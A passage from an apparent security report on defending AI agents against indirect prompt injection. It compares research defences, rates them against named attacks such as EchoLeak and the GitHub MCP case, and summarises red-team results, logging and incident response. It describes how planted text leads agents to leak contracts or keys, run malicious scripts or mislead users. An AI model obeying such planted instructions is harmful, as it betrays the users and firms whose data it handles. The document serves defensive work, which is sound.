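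AuthorityFlow completed 119 ordinary tasks, compared with 63 for CaMeL, but it let through 13 attacks and CaMeL let through one. AuthorityFlow relies on a language model to judge sources and evidence, so it cannot guarantee that it will block an attack. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, 24.3% of attacks succeeded. An attacker who knew about the judge might do better, but this test did not measure that.

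*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses a simpler signal, which is where an address came from. It allows the agent to send something to an address if the user named it or a tool returned it in its own field, such as the sender field of an email. It normally blocks an address that appears only in free text, such as the email's body. It doesn't need a plan for each task.

A strict version of this rule would stop the assistant from sending the report to the address in Bob's notes, even if the address was correct. SPILLWAY can therefore use a second model to check whether the user's request implies this recipient and this content. It never runs this check on an address that appeared in text its filter had already removed as a suspected instruction.

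In tests with three small or older models on AgentDojo, SPILLWAY let none of the 2,847 standard attacks redirect an action. The agents still completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.0% without a defence, and in a timing test each task took at most half a second longer. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% without a defence. But the researchers replayed texts that this model had already produced, so it could not adapt to SPILLWAY. They also did not run CaMeL for comparison.

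SPILLWAY protects only the destination of an action, so an attacker can still change what the agent tells the right person. A stranger who sends an email also controls its sender field, so SPILLWAY would treat the stranger's address as a legitimate reply address. Lim and colleagues tested this case and blocked the only attack that worked on the unprotected agent, but one attack is very little evidence.

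### Who writes the policies

Willison quotes CaMeL's designers as admitting that users have to write and maintain security policies. For each tool, someone must decide which sources may supply which details. An address from shared notes might be acceptable for sending a lunch menu but not a payslip. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones.

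FIDES reduces this work with three general policies for all tools, although someone still has to label the data. SPILLWAY infers much from names, for example by treating tools whose names begin with certain verbs as read-only, but someone still has to declare which of a new tool's inputs are destinations. AuthorityFlow and Zhao's *ClawGuard* derive rules from each request. This saves the most work, but the rules then depend on how a model interprets the request.

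Policies can also help reveal an attack before it succeeds, because an attacker who is refining a text will probably cause some blocked calls first. David C recommends logging these failures.

### Simpler designs with fewer abilities

A company can also avoid much of this complexity by building an assistant that does less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Invariant Labs, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper presents several designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for better security. An email assistant might only be able to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward a message to a fixed colleague. A planted instruction could make it choose the wrong action, but could not make it do anything other than these three.

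Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a team can apply without new software. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule is broader than Willison's three conditions for data theft. It is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

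Meta illustrates the problem with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads messages from anyone, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, as almost any useful email assistant would. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, such an agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

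The diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because an assistant with only the first two can still mislead its user. Meta more carefully says that the rule avoids the highest-impact consequences.

### When the user has to approve

Most of these designs ask the user to decide when the software can't. This works if the user knows something the software doesn't, such as Bob's real address. It works less well if the user sees only a general question about whether to send an email, or if the attacker's address looks almost the same as Bob's.

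Confirmation also depends on users reading the question. CaMeL's designers mention "user fatigue", and Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start approving them automatically. The direct evidence for this is thin. Willison's example is Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. His case shows that an expert can be fooled when tired, but not how often people approve harmful requests from an assistant. Invariant Labs' observation that many users switch to "Always Allow" is more relevant, but it includes no numbers.

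Even so, it makes sense to ask the user less often and more precisely. If the software requests approval for every tool call, the user can't tell which one matters. With labels, the software can let the assistant read the notes and open the report without asking, then ask one question about an address that came from the notes and isn't among the user's contacts. *ClawGuard* also asks the user about every call that its confirmed rules don't clearly cover, so an open-ended task could still produce many requests.

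### Use in products

Among these designs, human confirmation has the clearest record in products. Claude Desktop, for example, had it on by default in 2025, but in 2026 Rovo and Grok still opened web addresses containing private data without asking the user to confirm.

CaMeL, FIDES and SPILLWAY are available as research code that companies can build on. Their results come from simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and workplaces, so they don't yet show how the systems perform with real employees over months of use. Narrower permissions and the Rule of Two are easier to adopt now because they only require deciding which tools and data to connect.

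## Which defences would have stopped which attacks

No single defence covers all the attacks described so far. The table rates six kinds of defence against 12 of them. "Stops" means the defence, if built correctly, would have prevented the harm whatever the attacker wrote. "Weakens" means the attack would have worked less often, taken longer or exposed less. Nobody has tested every combination, so most ratings are inferences from how each attack worked.

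The column for approved destinations is based on a list with no services that forward requests. The column for narrow permissions is based on an assistant that has only the files, data fields and tools its task needs.

| Attack | Injection filters and training | Approved destinations only | Narrow permissions | Fixed plan with data labels | Daily query limit | Padding or batching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
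| EchoLeak | Weakens | Stops | Weakens | Weakens | No effect | No effect |
| SearchLeak | No effect | Stops | Weakens | Weakens | No effect | No effect |
| Two-cent transfer at Bunq | Weakens | No effect | Weakens | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Planted email that steals an SSH key | Weakens | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect |
| File uploaded to Rovo | Weakens | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect |
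| Issue read through GitHub's MCP server | Weakens | No effect | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect |
| postmark-mcp | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Copying a document store with questions | No effect | No effect | Weakens | No effect | Weakens | No effect |
| Membership inference | No effect | No effect | Weakens | No effect | No effect | No effect |
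| Inverting stolen embeddings | No effect | No effect | Weakens | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Private facts in web searches | No effect | No effect | Weakens | Weakens | No effect | No effect |
| Guessing topics from encrypted traffic | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Weakens |

A list of approved destinations would not have stopped the GitHub attack, because the data left through GitHub itself, which any list for that assistant would have had to include.

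The fixed plan does worse against EchoLeak than its test results suggest. CaMeL's planner would not have received the attacker's email, but its reader would have, possibly along with confidential documents. The reader could have put private text into an image address, and the program would have displayed that answer as planned. CaMeL prevents this only if its policy treats loading an image as sending data. In SearchLeak, the attacker also wrote the question, so the planner would have included the attack in its plan.

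No defence in the table stops the two-cent transfer, because the harm comes from a false message that the customer acts on. The bank could have ordinary software list the payments, with each description next to its sender's name. Customers would then see who wrote each description, but they would lose the assistant's summary.

None of the defences in the table would have helped against postmark-mcp either, because its users had chosen to send their email through it. Pinning the package version, which the table leaves out, would have helped.

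Data labels can also help when nobody has planted anything. If a sales figure is labelled employees-only, the software can refuse to put it in a web search, but it can't do the same for a secret the user typed into the question.

### Why privacy attacks need different measures

Most of the injection cases combine outside text, private data and a way to send data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products with such flaws and observes that their makers usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. Makers can't do this for customers who combine tools themselves. An email plugin and a web browser may each be safe alone, but an assistant that uses both has all three elements.

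A customer can copy a document store by asking permitted questions and saving the replies, so the company has no separate route for the data that it could block. It can only limit what the store contains, who can search it and how often. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports a related warning from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Where several customers share a system, one may be able to infer information about another's documents even though everyone has to log in.

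A thief with a copy of the embeddings doesn't need the assistant, and neither does someone watching the network. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory and tools, and argues more generally that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The result depends partly on how he draws the layers, but it is a good reason not to expect one product to cover everything.

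### A programme in order of effect for effort

No study compares what these measures cost with how many attacks they prevent, so the order below is a judgement. It starts with steps that need little new software and work even when the model follows the wrong instructions.

1. **List every source and every route out.** Sources include payment descriptions, customer reviews and plugin descriptions as well as email and web pages. Vissers and Van hamme note that it is hard to assess the risk of every piece of data that reaches a model indirectly. Routes out include images, links, web searches, generated files and public comments. Someone should test each route, because documentation can be wrong, as it was about Copilot's sandbox.

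2. **Remove one of the three conditions where possible.** An assistant that answers questions about the staff handbook doesn't need anyone's mailbox. A public chatbot that reads customer reviews doesn't need order histories.

3. **Block outgoing requests except to approved destinations.** The network or the assistant's software should enforce the list, not an instruction to the model. The team also has to remove services that fetch addresses for their users.

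4. **Cut permissions.** According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP calls its version of this principle "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. In practice, searches run with the rights of the person asking, and most plugins can read but not write.

5. **Separate sensitive tasks from web access.** This also keeps private facts out of search queries. It comes after the first four steps because employees will notice it most.

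6. **Add filters, logging and repeated testing.** Filters stop crude attacks, and logs help the team find the ones that get through.

A company that lets customers question a private store should first review what the store contains and set a daily query limit. A company that runs its own chatbot should also pad or batch the replies.

### Testing an assistant more than once

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. "Agent hijacking" is NIST's term for indirect prompt injection against agents.

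The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, then developed new attacks on some simulated office tasks and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack simulations, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's system.

CAISI also looked separately at five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on the first attempt and 80% after 25 attempts, but it varied widely by goal. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, while mass theft of files succeeded less often.

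Newer models are still vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, though some failed far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

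A security team can apply this by choosing the outcomes that would hurt it most, such as a leaked contract or a changed account number, and planting its own test texts in every source on its list. It should try each text many times, because even if 25 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 11%. The team should repeat the tests whenever the model, a plugin or a setting changes.

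### What a buyer can set and what only the developer can change

A company that buys an assistant can usually choose which apps it connects to, which employees may use it and whether it may search the web. The company also controls permissions in the connected systems, so it can restrict access to an old folder that everyone can read. It generally can't retrain the model, repair a sandbox, change how the app displays images or pad the traffic. It depends on the developer for these defences and should ask about them before signing a contract.

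Settings don't always do what their names suggest. Rovo still leaked data after PromptArmor switched off its web search. A buyer should therefore test a setting by asking the assistant to contact a server the buyer controls and checking whether a request arrives.

Some products combine many restrictions in one setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a mode in February for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads for data analysis, and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web.

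These limits would block leaks through images, as in EchoLeak, and through opened web addresses, as in the Grok attack. They don't stop the injection itself. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which has its own setting for approved domains.

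In centrally managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode also leaves administrators in control of connected apps. OpenAI advises against enabling any action in an untrusted app, or write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. Opening a pull request on a public GitHub project is one such write action, so an administrator who allowed it could make the GitHub attack possible even with Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI considers reading from trusted apps less risky, but warns that those apps can still supply the data an attacker wants to steal.

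On personal accounts and small business accounts that employees set up themselves, users can turn the mode off for a single chat. In managed workspaces, an administrator assigns the restrictions through a role, which suits a company better.

OpenAI designed the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it. Its announcement gives no attack success rates with the mode on and off, so a buyer can't tell how much protection they would gain by giving up the features it disables.

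### One company assistant before and after

Suppose an engineering firm has an assistant that reads employees' email, searches a store of contracts and project files, and searches the web. It can also open web pages, show images and send email. It searches the store through a service account that can read every file.

A competitor emails an employee a note about delivery delays that contains hidden instructions. Later, the employee asks an AI assistant why a project is late. The assistant retrieves the note and a confidential contract. It follows the instructions and opens a web address that contains the contract price, but its answer about the delay looks normal.

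The firm then makes these changes:

| Part of the assistant | Before | After | What employees lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Available in every chat | Only in chats without email or company files | Comparing a contract with public prices in one request |
| Email | Searched for every question | Searched only when the employee asks | Useful facts that are only in an email they forgot about |
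| Document store | Searched through the service account | Searched with the employee's own rights | Answers from files they may not open |
| Sending email | The assistant sends messages | The assistant writes drafts | Automatic replies |
| Replies | Show outside images and links | Show no outside images, and outside links only as plain text | Pictures and clickable links |

If the employee now asks the same question, the assistant doesn't search email, so the competitor's note stays out of the context. If the employee asks it to include email, the note and the contract may still both enter the context. The model may then follow the note's instructions, but it can't open an address, load an image or send a message.

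The employee can still look up public prices in a web chat and paste them into a company chat. The pasted text might contain instructions, but the company chat cannot send data out. Pasting contract text into the web chat, however, is dangerous, and the firm has to explain this to employees because software may not catch it.

Some risks remain. The note could still make the assistant report a false reason for the delay, or put the contract price into a draft that the employee sends without reading. Employees can still copy any document they are allowed to read. The search provider still sees whatever people type into web chats. Only the assistant's developer can hide the size and timing of the assistant's replies.

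A firm that bought the assistant might be unable to make all these changes. For example, the developer often controls how the assistant displays images and links. In that case, the firm could disconnect the contract store until the developer offers a setting for this.

### Where the guidance conflicts or lacks evidence

In August, OWASP (2026) published its latest list of the ten most serious risks for applications that use language models. Prompt injection is first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and then "excessive agency", which means too many tools, too many permissions or too much freedom to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. David C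 of the National Cyber Security Centre argues for the same approach.

According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the OWASP ranking and incident data for one quarter. The data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident count alone.

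OWASP attributes the low count to companies fighting injection hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach the databases. But the count could also be low because few criminals have tried or because victims don't notice. The web scans found few attempts at theft, and in laboratory tests many successful attacks left no trace in the assistant's answer.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate OWASP list for agents in December 2025. It gives EchoLeak as an example of "agent goal hijack" and the GitHub attack as an example of a supply chain vulnerability. The supply chain label could mislead a security team. Supply chain advice includes pinning versions and checking signatures, which would not have helped because GitHub's server was genuine. OWASP covers permissions, the defence that mattered here, under other headings.

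The presentation *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) recommends human approval for each action as one way to constrain agents, but it also lists people's excessive trust in agents as a risk. In its example, a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant said it had checked the rules. None of the guidance includes measurements of how many approvals a person can review carefully in a day.

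Sources also disagree about filters. Sotiropoulos puts input filtering first among the preventive measures, while Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate counts as failure in web security. Tests by Nasr and colleagues support Willison's view when the attacker is determined, so filters come last in the programme above.

Governments mostly recommend caution. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026) with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad access to sensitive data, according to TechInformed. ASD's ACSC, the Australian co-author, adds that companies should consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping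 tasks of little value. In August, the UK's NCSC again called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

NIST is still working on more detailed US guidance. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the government's standard catalogue of security controls to AI, which federal agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026. NIST plans separate versions for assistants, single agents and teams of agents, but as of 20 October it had released only an outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system. It is also publishing a series on agents' identities and permissions, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

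### What to log

The assistant's answers are a poor record of an attack, so the log has to cover what went into the model and what it did. For each request, a useful log contains:

- who asked, and the full question
- every retrieved passage, with its source and author
- every tool call, including the exact address, recipient or search query
- every call that a rule blocked and every approval a person gave
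- the reply as displayed, with any images and links
- the versions of the model, plugins and settings

After an injection, the most useful record is the source of each passage, because the team can use it to find the planted text. Sotiropoulos also recommends recording where data came from, and watching for unexpected tool use or communication with new parties. To spot someone copying a document store, the team can count how many different documents each account retrieves, because a copying attack keeps reaching new subjects while an employee usually returns to the same few.

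Customers can review only the activity records that the product makes available. OpenAI, for example, lets eligible enterprise and education administrators review some app activity. In several Copilot attacks, the final request to the attacker came from a Microsoft server, so the victim's firewall would not have recorded it. The contract should therefore specify which records the developer keeps, for how long, and how quickly the customer can get them.

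The logs will contain private documents and questions, so they need the same access limits as the originals. Deleting them quickly protects privacy but can hide slow attacks, such as one Chu describes in which planted text enters an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated conversation weeks later. A company could keep the full text briefly and the document identifiers, addresses and tool calls for longer.

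### How to respond to a suspected leak

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, divides the handling of AI agent incidents into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines an incident as something an agent did without direction from its operator or an attacker, which excludes theft through prompt injection. Security teams can use the same stages for prompt injection, but have to fill in the details themselves.

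For a suspected injection, a reasonable sequence is:

1. Disconnect the assistant's routes out, or switch it off for the affected employees. Save the logs and a copy of the suspicious email, page or file before anyone deletes it.
2. Search for the same text in other mailboxes and documents, and use the retrieval log to find every conversation that included it.
3. List everything in the context of those conversations and everything the assistant opened afterwards. If the log doesn't show what left, treat all of it as exposed.
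4. Cancel any passwords, keys or login sessions on that list.
5. Remove the planted text from the document store, from cached copies and from the assistant's memory. Otherwise it could start the attack again.
6. Tell the developer, the people whose data leaked and any regulator that the law requires the company to notify.
7. Repeat the attack in a test account, with several rewordings, before reconnecting anything.

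If a customer has been copying the document store, the team should suspend the account and treat every document it retrieved as disclosed, even if the replies only paraphrased them. If someone has stolen embeddings, the company should respond as if the documents themselves had been stolen. Someone who only watches encrypted traffic leaves nothing in the company's logs, so the team will probably never detect the attack and has to rely on padding or batching set up in advance.
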